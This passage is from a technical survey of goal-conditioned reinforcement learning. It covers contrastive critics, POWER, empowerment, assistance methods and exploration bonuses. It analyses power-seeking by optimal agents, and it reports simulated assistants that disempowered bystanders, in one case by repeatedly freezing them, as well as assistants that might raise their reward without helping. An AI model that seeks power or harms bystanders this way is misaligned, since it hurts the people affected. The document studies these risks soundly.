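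The average over typical goals is highest for states with ordinary futures, while the average over a state's own futures is highest for states with distinctive ones. These are the values of both averages in the four rooms for the random walker with γ = 0.5, using a critic without actions.

| Room | Over typical goals | Over own futures |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.21 |
| B | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| C | −0.33 | 0.35 |
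| D | −0.54 | 0.61 |

The two averages rank the rooms in opposite orders. B's futures are close to the overall visit frequencies. An agent that starts in D is often still there at the stopping time, and D is the rarest room, so D has the most distinctive futures even though it offers no choice of door. The contrast is even clearer for an inescapable pit, whose score over typical goals is minus infinity. Its score over its own futures is −log p(pit), which is very high if the data seldom contain the pit. A distinctive future is therefore not evidence of control. Empowerment, discussed in the next section, measures how much the agent's choice of action affects its future.

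The averages can also rank actions differently. For an agent in C, the doors to B and D score −0.41 and −0.58 over typical goals, but 0.40 and 0.50 over their own futures. An agent choosing by one average would take a different door from an agent choosing by the other, so it is not very informative to say that a critic contains "the" average over goals.

When γ is close to 1, both averages become small in a world as small as the four rooms, because over such a long horizon the starting point has little effect on where the agent is likely to be. At γ = 0.99, even D's divergence is only about 0.0003. In a large maze that takes thousands of steps to explore, the starting point still affects where the agent is likely to be a hundred steps later, so the averages can stay large. They measure how a state's future compares with the data over a particular horizon, which is rather different from closeness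 on the map.

The critic's score is still related to temporal distance. If a single policy without memory collected the data, the score equals c(g) minus the successor distance to g. The average of c(g) over typical goals is the same for every state, so the average score ranks states by how near typical goals are in successor distance. Ordinary travel times gave no ranking because fast and slow arrivals canceled exactly. Successor distance takes the logarithm of an average of powers of γ, which gives more weight to quick arrivals, so the two no longer cancel exactly.

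For a critic that uses an inner product, the average over typical goals is easy to extract. Eysenbach and colleagues score a pair as φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g), so averaging over goals gives

$$\sum_g p(g)\,\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\bar\psi$$

where ψ̄ is the average goal vector. A fixed linear readout of φ(s, a) therefore recovers the average exactly. It exists for any such critic, however badly trained, though the result equals the divergence only if the scores are accurate. The same shortcut does not work for critics that score pairs by the Euclidean distance between their vectors.

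A loss such as the forward softmax allows the critic's score to include an arbitrary goal-independent term c(s, a), which adds the same amount to both averages. A high average could then come from the agent's likely futures or from this offset. Subtracting the average over typical goals from the average over the agent's own futures cancels the offset and leaves the sum of the two divergences. The offset can also be isolated by computing the log-sum-exp of the scores over typical goals, which is the quantity that the penalty in contrastive training acts on. For an otherwise optimal critic, this quantity equals c(s, a) plus a constant, so any variation between states or actions must come from the offset or from errors in the critic.

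### POWER and the benefit of knowing the goal

For a fixed policy, averaging occupancy over goals gives every state the same score. The score can vary between states when the agent chooses the best policy for each goal, and one measure of power in reinforcement learning is based on this choice.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R and average the optimal value over a distribution of reward functions. They make two adjustments. First, they subtract the reward for the starting state, since the agent has no control over being there. Second, they rescale the result so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is

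$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s) - R(s)\big]$$

In one example, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose between its current state and another, and stay in either forever, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

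Suppose instead that each reward function gives 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, with every state equally likely to be the rewarding one. POWER is then the highest occupancy of the goal that the agent can achieve from the next step onwards, averaged over goals. In the four rooms with γ = 0.5, it is 0.37 for A, 0.48 for B, 0.47 for C and 0.31 for D. Any fixed policy would score 0.25 from every room, so the amount above 0.25 is what the agent gains by adapting its behavior to the goal. D scores above 0.25 despite its single door because the agent has choices to make later. In a world with four states, a pit scores exactly 0.25 because the agent's actions there have no effect.

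B and C no longer tie, because this reward depends on how often the agent can return to its goal as well as on how soon it first arrives. The room farthest from C is A, which the agent can revisit every two steps by going to B and back. The room farthest from B is D, which it can revisit only every four steps. The delay from B therefore reduces the reward slightly less than the delay from C.

Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and change only the rewards attached to its states, a setup that goal-reaching agents do not always fit. The probability-based reward in contrastive learning fits, since it gives a reward for each visit to the goal. But many goal-reaching tasks end on arrival, which in effect gives each goal its own environment. A reward of 1 on first arrival then leads to decay centrality, and B and C tie again. A penalty of 1 for every step until arrival, without discounting,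 leads to the mean optimal distance, which can be infinite. POWER also differs from these measures over long time horizons. As γ approaches 1, it approaches an average reward per step, so the time needed to reach the goal stops mattering. All four rooms then have a POWER of 0.44, and at γ = 0.99 the best and worst differ by only about 0.004. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ.

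A state's POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If the distribution always rewards the same dead end, that dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across every way of reassigning the rewards to different states. If one state offers all the options of another, up to a relabeling of states, it has more POWER in at least half of the cases where their POWER differs. When every state is equally likely to be the goal, reassigning rewards leaves the distribution unchanged, so the state with more options always has at least as much POWER. Real goal-conditioned agents usually have a narrower set of goals. A robot trained to arrange blocks might never be asked to knock them off the table, and a state that is useful for every conceivable goal may then be no more useful than another for the goals the robot receives.

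The required symmetry is also hard to satisfy. From A, an agent can leave for good and alternate between B and C. No policy from B visits its starting room only once, so B does not offer a copy of all of A's useful options. The theorem therefore doesn't rank these two rooms, even though B has more POWER when all goals are equally likely.

All these results describe optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave learned policies to future work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes a theorem that optimal value functions encode the dynamics of a deterministic environment. Measures of control that depend only on those dynamics can therefore, in principle, be computed from a complete and accurate set of optimal values, but an agent with those values need not use such measures. Even an optimal agent need not seek POWER. Turner and colleagues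 describe an environment where moving to a state with more POWER is a detour for most reward functions. POWER is a mean, so a few goals for which a state is extremely useful can raise it even when most goals favor going elsewhere.

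## Measuring control with the same representations

A contrastive critic's averages over goals do not separate the effect of the agent's actions from how distinctive its future would be regardless of them. Empowerment does separate the two, and contrastive representations can also estimate it, but this requires a second critic.

### Empowerment in the four rooms

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of how good a situation is that would work for any animal or robot. Their examples included money, social status and mobility in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves a player can make. All of these give more options. But counting actions is not enough, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. They therefore borrowed a quantity from communication theory, the capacity of a channel. The agent's next n actions are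 the message sent, and what its sensors register afterwards is the message received. If the agent can observe the full state, the definition is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\, s_n \mid s)$$

Here I is the mutual information, the average amount that learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent could be in after n steps.

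An agent in C can move to B or D in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An agent in D can only move to A, so its one-step empowerment is 0 bits. With two steps, an agent in B has three routes, but they all end in B or D, so its empowerment is still 1 bit. If the agent could also stand still, we would count all the rooms within n steps.

| Room | One step | Two steps | One step, may wait | Two steps, may wait |
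|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.58 |

Chance can reduce empowerment. If an agent in C went through the wrong door one time in ten, its one-step empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0.53. But the sticky door, which opens on only one attempt in ten, leaves C's empowerment at 1 bit, even though D is now ten attempts away on average. An agent that tries the sticky door ends up in C or D, and never in B, so its choice of door can still be inferred from the result. Empowerment measures how distinguishable the results of actions are, which is not quite the same as how easily the agent can reach a chosen state.

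### Empowerment and closeness

In a deterministic world where the agent can wait, there is an exact link between empowerment and outgoing closeness. The number of states within n steps is 2 to the power of the n-step empowerment. A state at distance d is out of reach at horizons 0 to d − 1, so it adds 1 to the count of unreached states at d different horizons. The total distance from s to all other states is therefore

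$$\sum_g d^*(s,g) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\big(|S| - 2^{\mathcal{E}_n(s)}\big)$$

where |S| is the number of states and all of them are reachable. For B this gives (4 − 1) + (4 − 3) = 4, which matches its distances of 1, 1 and 2. Closeness thus combines empowerment at every horizon, while empowerment at a single horizon gives only part of the picture.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested how well empowerment over a single short horizon predicts closeness. Their first world was a grid with an agent and a box it could push. The agent could stand still or move in four directions, and a state consisted of the agent's position and the box's position. They started with the agent on top of the box and followed every sequence of 30 actions, which produced a graph of 419,121 states. They compared closeness with 3-, 5- and 7-step empowerment, using only states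 where the box was still in its original place.

Near the box, empowerment and closeness both rose as the agent approached it, because an agent that can push the box can bring about more different states. The paper's map of empowerment ranges from 5.92 to 7.79 bits, or about 60 to 220 reachable states. Where the agent was too far away to reach the box within the horizon, empowerment was the same everywhere, while closeness continued to vary. Longer horizons moved this boundary outwards.

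The correlation may be partly due to how Anthony and colleagues built the graph. It contains only states within 30 steps of the box, so states near the box are in the middle partly by construction. They found that closeness followed nearly the same pattern in graphs of 20, 25 and 30 steps, but all three graphs started from the same place.

The second world was a scale-free graph of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Each new node came with three links, preferably to nodes that already had many. Among the most central nodes, closeness correlated strongly with two-step empowerment and even more strongly with three-step empowerment. At longer horizons the correlation weakened for central nodes, because an agent could reach almost the whole graph from any of them. Empowerment also saturates in the four rooms after three steps, when an agent that may wait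 has 2 bits everywhere.

Anthony and colleagues describe both correlations as strong, but show them only as plots, without coefficients. They also expected that a local version of closeness would have correlated similarly. That seems likely, since their formula for empowerment counts states using the same shortest paths that closeness adds up.

A more general result came much later. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, replace fixed action sequences with skills, which are policies that can react to what happens, and look at the state at a random, geometrically distributed stopping time. Each policy available from a starting state s gives a distribution over future states. Let P(s) be the set of all these distributions. They prove that the maximum empowerment is

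$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \min_q \max_{p\in P(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The distribution q is the best single compromise between all the available futures, and empowerment is how far the most extreme future is from q. This result holds in environments with randomness, but empowerment measures the size of a set of futures, not the average number of steps to a goal. Ji and colleagues call the resulting states central, but this kind of centrality is different from closeness.

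Their small gridworlds show why the difference matters. In one, a key gave access to extra parts of the grid, and the most empowered state was in the middle of the room with the key in hand. Standing in the same place without the key was less empowered. In another, with γ = 0.95, the highest empowerment values followed the position of a narrow doorway. Ji and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that used temporal distances to identify central or bottleneck states.

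### Two critics and their difference

Maximum empowerment is hard to compute in large environments because it requires searching over all possible behavior. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduced an alternative that takes less computation, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) designed it for an assistant that doesn't know what a person wants and helps by trying to give the person's actions more influence over the future.

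1. Record the state s, the person's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R, and a state g from a random, geometrically distributed number of steps later.
2. Train a contrastive critic φ(s, a_R, a_H)ᵀψ(g) on these examples.
3. Train another critic, φ′(s, a_R)ᵀψ(g), without the person's action.
4. Subtract the second score from the first, and give the assistant the difference as its reward.
5. Update the assistant by reinforcement learning, collect more experience, and repeat.

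Both optimal scores contain −log p(g), which cancels. Up to a constant, the difference is

$$\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{p(g\mid s,a_R)}$$

This difference is positive if knowing the person's action makes g more likely. Its average over the person's actions and the futures that follow them equals the mutual information between action and future. The subtraction works because both critics use the symmetrized contrastive loss. With a forward softmax, each critic could have its own goal-independent term, and the two terms might not cancel.

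The four rooms show what the second critic adds. If we leave out the assistant, a critic's average score over an agent's own futures splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(g\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(g)\big) = I(a;g\mid s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(g\mid s)\,\|\,p(g)\big)$$

The mutual information on the right measures control, and the remaining divergence measures how distinctive the room's future is regardless of the action. For the random walker with γ = 0.5, room D's average is 0.61 nats, all from distinctiveness. The control part is 0 in rooms A and D, and about 0.1 nats (0.15 bits) in B and C.

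Successor distances contain the same quantity. For the policy that collected the data, d(s, g) − d(s, a, g) equals log p(g | s, a) − log p(g | s). The mutual information is therefore the average amount by which choosing an action shortens the distance to the futures that follow. Ji and colleagues derive a version of this for skills. The relationship does not hold for optimal distances. Temporal Metric Distillation, for example, requires d(s, g) to be no greater than d(s, a, g) for every action and goal, so the difference can never be positive.

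### Actual influence and possible influence

Myers, Ellis and colleagues define effective empowerment as the mutual information between the person's action and the future under the current behavior of both the person and the assistant, summed over time with discounting. Maximum empowerment, which Ji and colleagues call potential empowerment, is what the best possible behavior could achieve. The gap can be large: the random walker in C has an effective empowerment of 0.15 bits but a one-step maximum of 1 bit. This is partly because the horizons differ, and partly because the walker's later random moves weaken the link between its first choice and where it ends up.

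Someone who always takes the same door in C has no effective empowerment there, because seeing the action gives no new information. In general, effective empowerment cannot exceed the uncertainty about the person's next action. Maximizing it could therefore favor situations where people are hard to predict, even if they have a settled and sensible plan.

Effective empowerment also depends on correlation. Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information alone does not distinguish cause from effect, while channel capacity assumes that the agent is free to choose its actions. A person in C might tap the left wall before heading to B and the right wall before heading to D. The taps don't affect where the person goes, but they predict it, so they would raise the influence estimated by the two critics. Including the person's goal in the state would remove this problem, but ESR is meant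 for cases where the assistant does not know the goal.

### What empowerment guarantees about reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues proved a theorem linking effective empowerment to the average reward J that the person obtains. For γ sufficiently close to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

The theorem makes three assumptions about the person and the environment.

- The person's reward function is a uniformly random way of dividing value among the states, so no state is more likely to matter than another.
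- For some pair of policies, every state has a positive probability of occurring later. This is the ergodicity assumption.
- The person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its value and β measures how consistently the person picks better actions.

Under these assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees some average reward across people with different goals, but not that any particular person will do well. The guarantee is weaker for more consistent people. With β = 10, for example, an empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

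The proof relies on the limit as γ approaches 1, where the future state no longer depends directly on the current state or action. The action still predicts the future, but only because it reveals something about the person's reward. In this limit, empowerment reflects what the person's actions reveal more than what they control. The standard assistant in the experiments used γ = 0.9, so the theorem explains little about why it worked.

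Ji and colleagues give a related guarantee for an agent that learns a set of skills and then picks the best one for a new reward function. They draw the reward for each state independently from a normal distribution. If the reference distribution is uniform, the variance of each reward equals the number of states. The best skill's average return is then at least about half the mutual information between skills and future states, measured in nats. The bound assumes a finite set of states.

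Empowerment also cannot rank states by usefulness. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an agent can reliably reach either of two places from one starting state. From another, it can aim for any of three places but sometimes ends up in the wrong one. The first state has more empowerment, but the second gives a better average return. The problem is worse in continuous worlds. A robot that could place its arm at a thousand distinguishable points within a millimeter would have about 10 bits of empowerment, but this would hardly help with a reward that varies smoothly over a meter. Ji and colleagues prove that such cases can be arbitrarily extreme, both in continuous worlds and in finite worlds where rewards depend mainly on things the agent cannot control. As with POWER, the usefulness of an empowered state depends on which goals are likely.

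### Helping simulated people

The main earlier method is Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), from Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020). In one test, a simulated person stood in a small grid behind blocks that only the assistant could move. When four blocks surrounded the person, an assistant that maximized empowerment got them to the goal every time, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from two candidates also always succeeded, and took 2.57 steps. When every space was a candidate, its success rate fell to 50%, because it sometimes moved a block onto the real goal. Maximizing empowerment was therefore slower, but safer when the goal was uncertain.

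For larger problems, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a rough proxy, the variance of the final states in random simulations. The proxy was good enough to help people land a simulated spacecraft.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues made the grid harder by using 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With 2 blocks, ESR eventually earned about as much reward as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. An ESR assistant that maximized only the immediate reward, without planning ahead, did far worse than the standard version.

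They also tested ESR in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The "human" was a network trained to imitate human play. The table shows the average reward for each kitchen layout. Reward inference estimates the person's reward function and then helps to maximize it.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
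| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Its margin over AvE in Cramped Room was larger, but AvE scored so far below random there that it must have been getting in the way. Reward inference also scored below random. In a narrow kitchen, much of an assistant's contribution may come from not blocking the cook, and the experiments do not separate this from more active help.

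In one recorded episode of Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant cooperated more actively. It waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full. Filling that pot might have finished a dish sooner, but following the person made the person's choice matter more.

### Rewarding distance from earlier states

Temporal distances can also encourage exploration. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, train an agent whose environment changes from one episode to the next and seldom gives any reward. Their method, ETD, learns the successor distance with the same combination of a quasimetric and a goal-only term c(g) as Contrastive Metric Distillation. At each step the agent receives a bonus equal to the smallest distance from any state it has already visited in the episode to its new state:

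$$b_{t+1} = \min_{0\le k\le t} d(s_k, s_{t+1})$$

The minimum includes the state the agent has just left. In a deterministic world, the optimal distance from that state to the current one is at most one step. With optimal distances, the bonus would therefore be 1 for every new state and 0 for every repeated one, so it would only show whether the agent had visited the state before.

Behavioral distances make the bonus more informative. Suppose an episode starts in C and the distances come from the random walker, with γ close to 1. The bonus is about 5 steps for entering D and 2 for entering B, because the walker usually takes longer to find D. So the bonus favors places the current policy rarely reaches. An empowerment reward would instead favor B, which has two doors, over D, which has one.

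ETD learned faster than the other exploration methods on eight difficult MiniGrid tasks, where an agent has to find keys, open doors and move obstacles. On the hardest task, it reached near-optimal performance within 20 million steps, about half as many as the strongest alternative needed. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the observations, a leading method that counts visits failed completely because no observation repeated, but ETD still worked. ETD also matched or outperformed the other methods in two environments with image observations. Removing the asymmetric part of the distance made almost no difference in the tasks where they tried it, probably because most moves in those tasks are about as easy to reverse as to make.

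ESR and ETD show that a learned representation of future states can guide behavior without a commanded goal. In both cases, a designer chose a formula to compute from the representation and trained a policy to maximize the result. The agent's preference comes from that formula, since ETD sends agents to places that are hard to reach, while an empowerment reward would send them to places where they have more control. A goal-conditioned agent could have a similar representation without any such preference. These experiments do not show that it would develop such a preference on its own, because its policy learns to reach commanded goals and receives no bonus for control or novelty.

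### Who gets the control

Myers, Ellis and colleagues warn that people don't always want more empowerment. For example, having a child limits where a family can go on vacation, but an assistant should not try to prevent people from having children. An assistant that can limit its own observations might also find a way to raise its reward without helping. Someone could reverse the sign of the reward and train an assistant to reduce a political opponent's control. The researchers also stress that designers have to decide whom to empower.

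This choice is becoming more practical as researchers apply effective empowerment to language models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses it to measure an agent's capability, relying on the same assumption that rewards are uniform across states. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses effective empowerment to train assistants.

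In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the kind of grid that Du and colleagues used. The assistant learned to help one user, either by maximizing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. They then checked whether the bystander's effective empowerment was lower with this assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each level of the assistant's abilities.

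| Assistant's abilities | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Pushes and pulls nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each percentage is the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment. Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but their definition counts any decrease, however small. If the estimates are noisy, an assistant with no systematic effect would seem to harm the bystander in about half of the layouts. Most of the table is therefore hard to interpret. Only the 96% is clearly alarming, and in that case the assistant learned to freeze the bystander repeatedly whenever the user was nearby. The assistant that maximized empowerment had less reason to do this, perhaps because its calculation assumed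 that the bystander would move at random.

Individual layouts show how an assistant can harm a bystander without being rewarded for it. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on that goal, blocking access for the rest of the episode. Another never freed a bystander trapped in a corner, because doing so would not have helped the user.

In a separate set of 110 layouts, where agents had to collect a key before reaching their goal, the assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less.

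## When a goal-independent term can change the action

If a goal-conditioned agent gets no bonus for control or novelty but still favors some states whatever its goal, the preference must come from the scores it uses to compare actions or from the policy that learns from those scores.

### The parts of a critic's score

We can write any critic as a sum of four parts:

$$f(s,a,g) = u(s) + v(g) + w(s,a) + r(s,a,g)$$

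The agent only compares actions in its current state for its current goal, so u(s) and v(g) are the same for every action and cancel. They also cancel if the agent picks actions at random with probabilities proportional to e to the power f, because they multiply every action's weight by the same factor. So neither a goal's frequency in the data nor c(g) in Contrastive Metric Distillation can directly affect the agent's choice of action. Only w(s, a) can raise the same action's score relative to the others for every goal.

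A term that depends only on the current state cancels when the agent compares actions, but a term that depends on the next state does not, because different actions lead to different next states. QRL, for example, scores an action by the distance from the predicted next state to the goal. If its network made all the distances from B a little too short, the error would not affect the choice of an agent in B, but it would make an agent in C favor the door to B.

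Terms that depend only on the goal can still have an indirect effect. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a value function that is off by a constant factor for each goal. The factor does not change how states rank for that goal or which changes improve the policy, but it changes how much each goal counts in training. The paper describes an exception for goals that specify only some features of a state, such as a robot's position but not its posture. Several states can achieve such a goal, and the rescaling may favor some of them over others.

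The split into four parts is not unique, since we could move any function of s and a from w to r. A natural way to choose one split is to use the advantage, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as the Q-function minus the value function. It measures how much better an action is than the average action in that state. We set w(s, a) to the action's advantage averaged over goals, so that r averages to zero. These are the scores for an agent in B, using the negative of the optimal distance through each door.

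| Goal | Door to A | Door to C | Advantage of the door to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| C | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| D | −4 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | −2.67 | −2.00 | 0.33 |

So w is ⅓ for the door to C and −⅓ for the door to A, even though this critic is perfect and always leads to a shortest route. When the goal is A, r is −4/3 for the door to C, which outweighs w. A nonzero w in a trained critic is therefore not evidence of an unwanted preference, because it may only reflect that C is nearer to most goals.

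A critic can also have a part that ignores the goal without having a goal-independent term in its score. *Bilinear value networks* (2022) builds a critic from one network that takes the state and action, and another that takes the state and goal. The first represents what happens next, and the second represents where to go. The critic multiplies their outputs, so the first network's effect on the score still depends on the goal.

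### How strong the preference has to be

Suppose an agent in B has A as its goal, and we subtract from each door's score a penalty of λ times the mean distance from the next room to A, C and D. That mean is 5/3 from A and 1 from C. The door to A now scores −1 − 5λ/3 and the door to C scores −3 − λ. The agent chooses the door to C, which leads away from its goal, only if λ is greater than 3.

We can apply a similar penalty everywhere by using each room's mean distance to the other three rooms, which is 2.00 for A and D and 1.33 for B and C. The threshold in B is still 3, and an agent in C with D as its goal turns back to B at the same threshold. If its goal is A instead, any positive λ breaks the tie between the two routes in favor of B. In every other case the penalty favors the door that the agent would take anyway.

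Below the threshold, the preference changes a single decision and adds no steps. Above it, an agent in B or C never reaches A or D, because it moves back and forth forever between B and C, the two best-connected rooms. A larger map would have many intermediate cases, where a moderate preference causes a short detour.

An agent that chooses doors at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, has no sharp threshold. If each door's probability is proportional to e^score, with scores measured in steps, the agent in B takes the wrong door to A 12% of the time without the penalty and 21% of the time with λ = 1.

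The scores of a contrastive critic can be so close together that a λ much smaller than 3 could change the action. With γ = 0.99, an arbitrary offset of about 0.02 would be enough to outweigh a detour of two steps.

Subtracting the penalty is equivalent to counting w an additional λ times. Dividing every score by 1 + λ does not change which door scores highest, so the agent would make the same choices if w stayed the same and r shrank to 1/(1 + λ) of its proper size, which is a quarter at the threshold. An agent that partly ignores its goal can therefore act as if it favored well-connected rooms.

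### Three ways a shared term could arise

In theory, w could become too influential in at least three ways, but nobody seems to have measured any of them in a trained goal-conditioned agent.

A goal-independent term can change the action when the loss leaves that term undetermined, as the forward softmax does. The log-sum-exp penalty counteracts this only weakly. An undetermined term could favor any action, such as always turning left, so something else would have to make it favor central states in particular.

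The shape of the critic might provide one. If the score is the negative Euclidean distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g), actions rank in the same order by squared distance, which we can expand around the average goal vector ψ̄:

$$-\lVert\phi-\psi(g)\rVert^2 = -\lVert\phi-\bar\psi\rVert^2 + 2(\phi-\bar\psi)^{\top}(\psi(g)-\bar\psi) - \lVert\psi(g)-\bar\psi\rVert^2$$

The last term depends only on the goal, so it cancels when actions are compared. The first term is the same for every goal and favors actions whose vectors are near the middle of the goal vectors. This follows from the algebra, which does not show whether the middle of the goal vectors corresponds to the middle of the map.

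The goal encoder might also fail to distinguish goals. If A, C and D all had the same vector, an agent in B could do no better than minimize the average distance to them, so it would always go to C. If only A and D shared a vector, both doors would give the same average distance when the two goals were equally common in training. Otherwise, the agent would favor the more common goal. A poor encoder can produce a preference for frequent goals as well as for central rooms.

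*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) gives the example of a fork in the road, where two goals are equally far away but require opposite actions. A and C are like this for an agent in B, so an encoder that only preserved each goal's distance from B would give them the same encoding. However, *HIQL* (2023) proves that in a deterministic world, an encoding that preserves each goal's optimal value from every state also preserves the best actions. The two results are compatible because an agent in B chooses a door by comparing distances from the next rooms, and A and C are not equally far from those rooms. The proof requires exact values, so an encoder with small errors could still confuse goals when two actions score almost the same.

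Third, the policy network may be too small to represent the action the critic scores highest for every state and goal, even if the critic is accurate. Where the policy cannot represent separate actions for separate goals, training pushes it towards the action with the best average score, which is the one with the highest w.

An experiment by Swaminathan and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about what limits these policies. They widened the baseline's policy network until it had as many parameters as their direction-and-distance version. The baseline still succeeded less than 5% of the time on the easiest pushing task, compared with 55% for their version, so in that task the way the policy received its goal mattered far more than the width of its network. The low success rate doesn't show that the baseline favored the same states for every goal, though, because a policy can fail for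 other reasons.

### Shared waypoints

An agent may also pass through central states for most of its goals without valuing them, because routes to different goals overlap. In the four-room example, the shortest routes for the 12 possible journeys between different rooms pass through B 3.5 times, A and C twice each, and D half a time, if we count a room only when it comes between the start and the goal and split the tie from C to A evenly. Network researchers call this measure betweenness. To an observer who counted visits, the agent would seem to like B and avoid D, even though it was only taking the shortest routes.

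Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the overlap between routes. A planner takes the current state s and a goal g and proposes a waypoint w. A policy is planning invariant if it behaves the same way whether its commanded goal is the final goal or the waypoint:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g) = \pi(a\mid s,w), \qquad w = \mathrm{PLAN}(s,g)$$

They prove that for any planner that picks waypoints on shortest routes under some quasimetric, there is a planning-invariant policy that always moves to reduce the same quasimetric. When each action takes one step, this follows from the triangle inequality. If w is on a shortest route from s to g, then d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g), so an action that brings the agent one step closer to w must also bring it one step closer to g. Because of ties, the theorem claims only that such a policy exists. For example,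 if B and D are both on shortest routes from C to A, an agent in C with A as its goal might go through B while the planner proposes D.

Planning invariance also helps an agent reach distant goals. Suppose the agent takes the best action for every goal up to some distance, from every starting state. If it is planning invariant, it also takes the best action for goals twice as far away, since it can treat a halfway point as the goal. Repeating the argument extends this to any distance. Myers and colleagues call this horizon generalization.

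The first test used a table of average travel times, measured from short runs in a simple navigation task. An agent that followed these times directly did worse on distant goals. Repeating path relaxation until the table stopped changing let the agent reach distant goals almost as reliably as near ones. Waypoints from a planner then no longer improved its success rate.

Myers and colleagues then repeated the comparison using neural networks. Contrastive Metric Distillation was the most planning invariant, keeping about 80% of its success rate when the distance to the goal doubled, while contrastive critics based on Euclidean distance kept about half. In a winding maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the quasimetric version kept 93% of its success rate when the distance increased from 15 to 30 meters, while the standard version kept 10%. The gap was much smaller for a simulated humanoid,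 where the quasimetric version kept 69% and the standard version kept 60%.

These experiments measured planning invariance by comparing success rates with and without waypoints, not by checking that the agent took the same actions. Their random policy was perfectly planning invariant because it ignored its goal, though it was bad at reaching even nearby goals. A policy that always went to a central room, whatever its goal, would be too. Planning invariance alone therefore cannot distinguish an agent that takes efficient routes from one that mostly ignores its goal.

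Swaminathan and colleagues directly compared the actions agents take toward a goal with those they take toward a waypoint. They used three trained policies for a moving point in a maze and, for 20,000 start-goal pairs per policy, replaced the goal with the midpoint of a shortest route to it. The cosine between the new and original actions, which is 1 when the two point the same way, averaged 0.789. With a target equally far from the start but off the route, the average was −0.072. These agents therefore treat a waypoint much like the final goal, and they don't simply ignore their target.

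In another test, reversing the direction supplied to trained policies for a wheeled robot reduced success from 45.8% to 0.2%. This result is hard to reconcile with a large goal-independent preference, but a small one that only broke ties could easily have gone unnoticed.

Doing the same in a task where a robot pushes a puck reduced success from 35.9% to 2.9%, but the robot still touched the puck frequently. The robot has to touch the puck to move it anywhere, so contact is a waypoint for almost every goal. This is a simpler explanation for the frequent contact than a preference for touching the puck regardless of the goal.

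### Exploration with a single goal

Shared waypoints cannot explain how an agent behaves before it knows any route to its goal. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) studies this case with a small change to contrastive reinforcement learning. The agent always receives the same difficult goal while it collects data, instead of a range of goals. The policy still trains on many goals sampled from the data.

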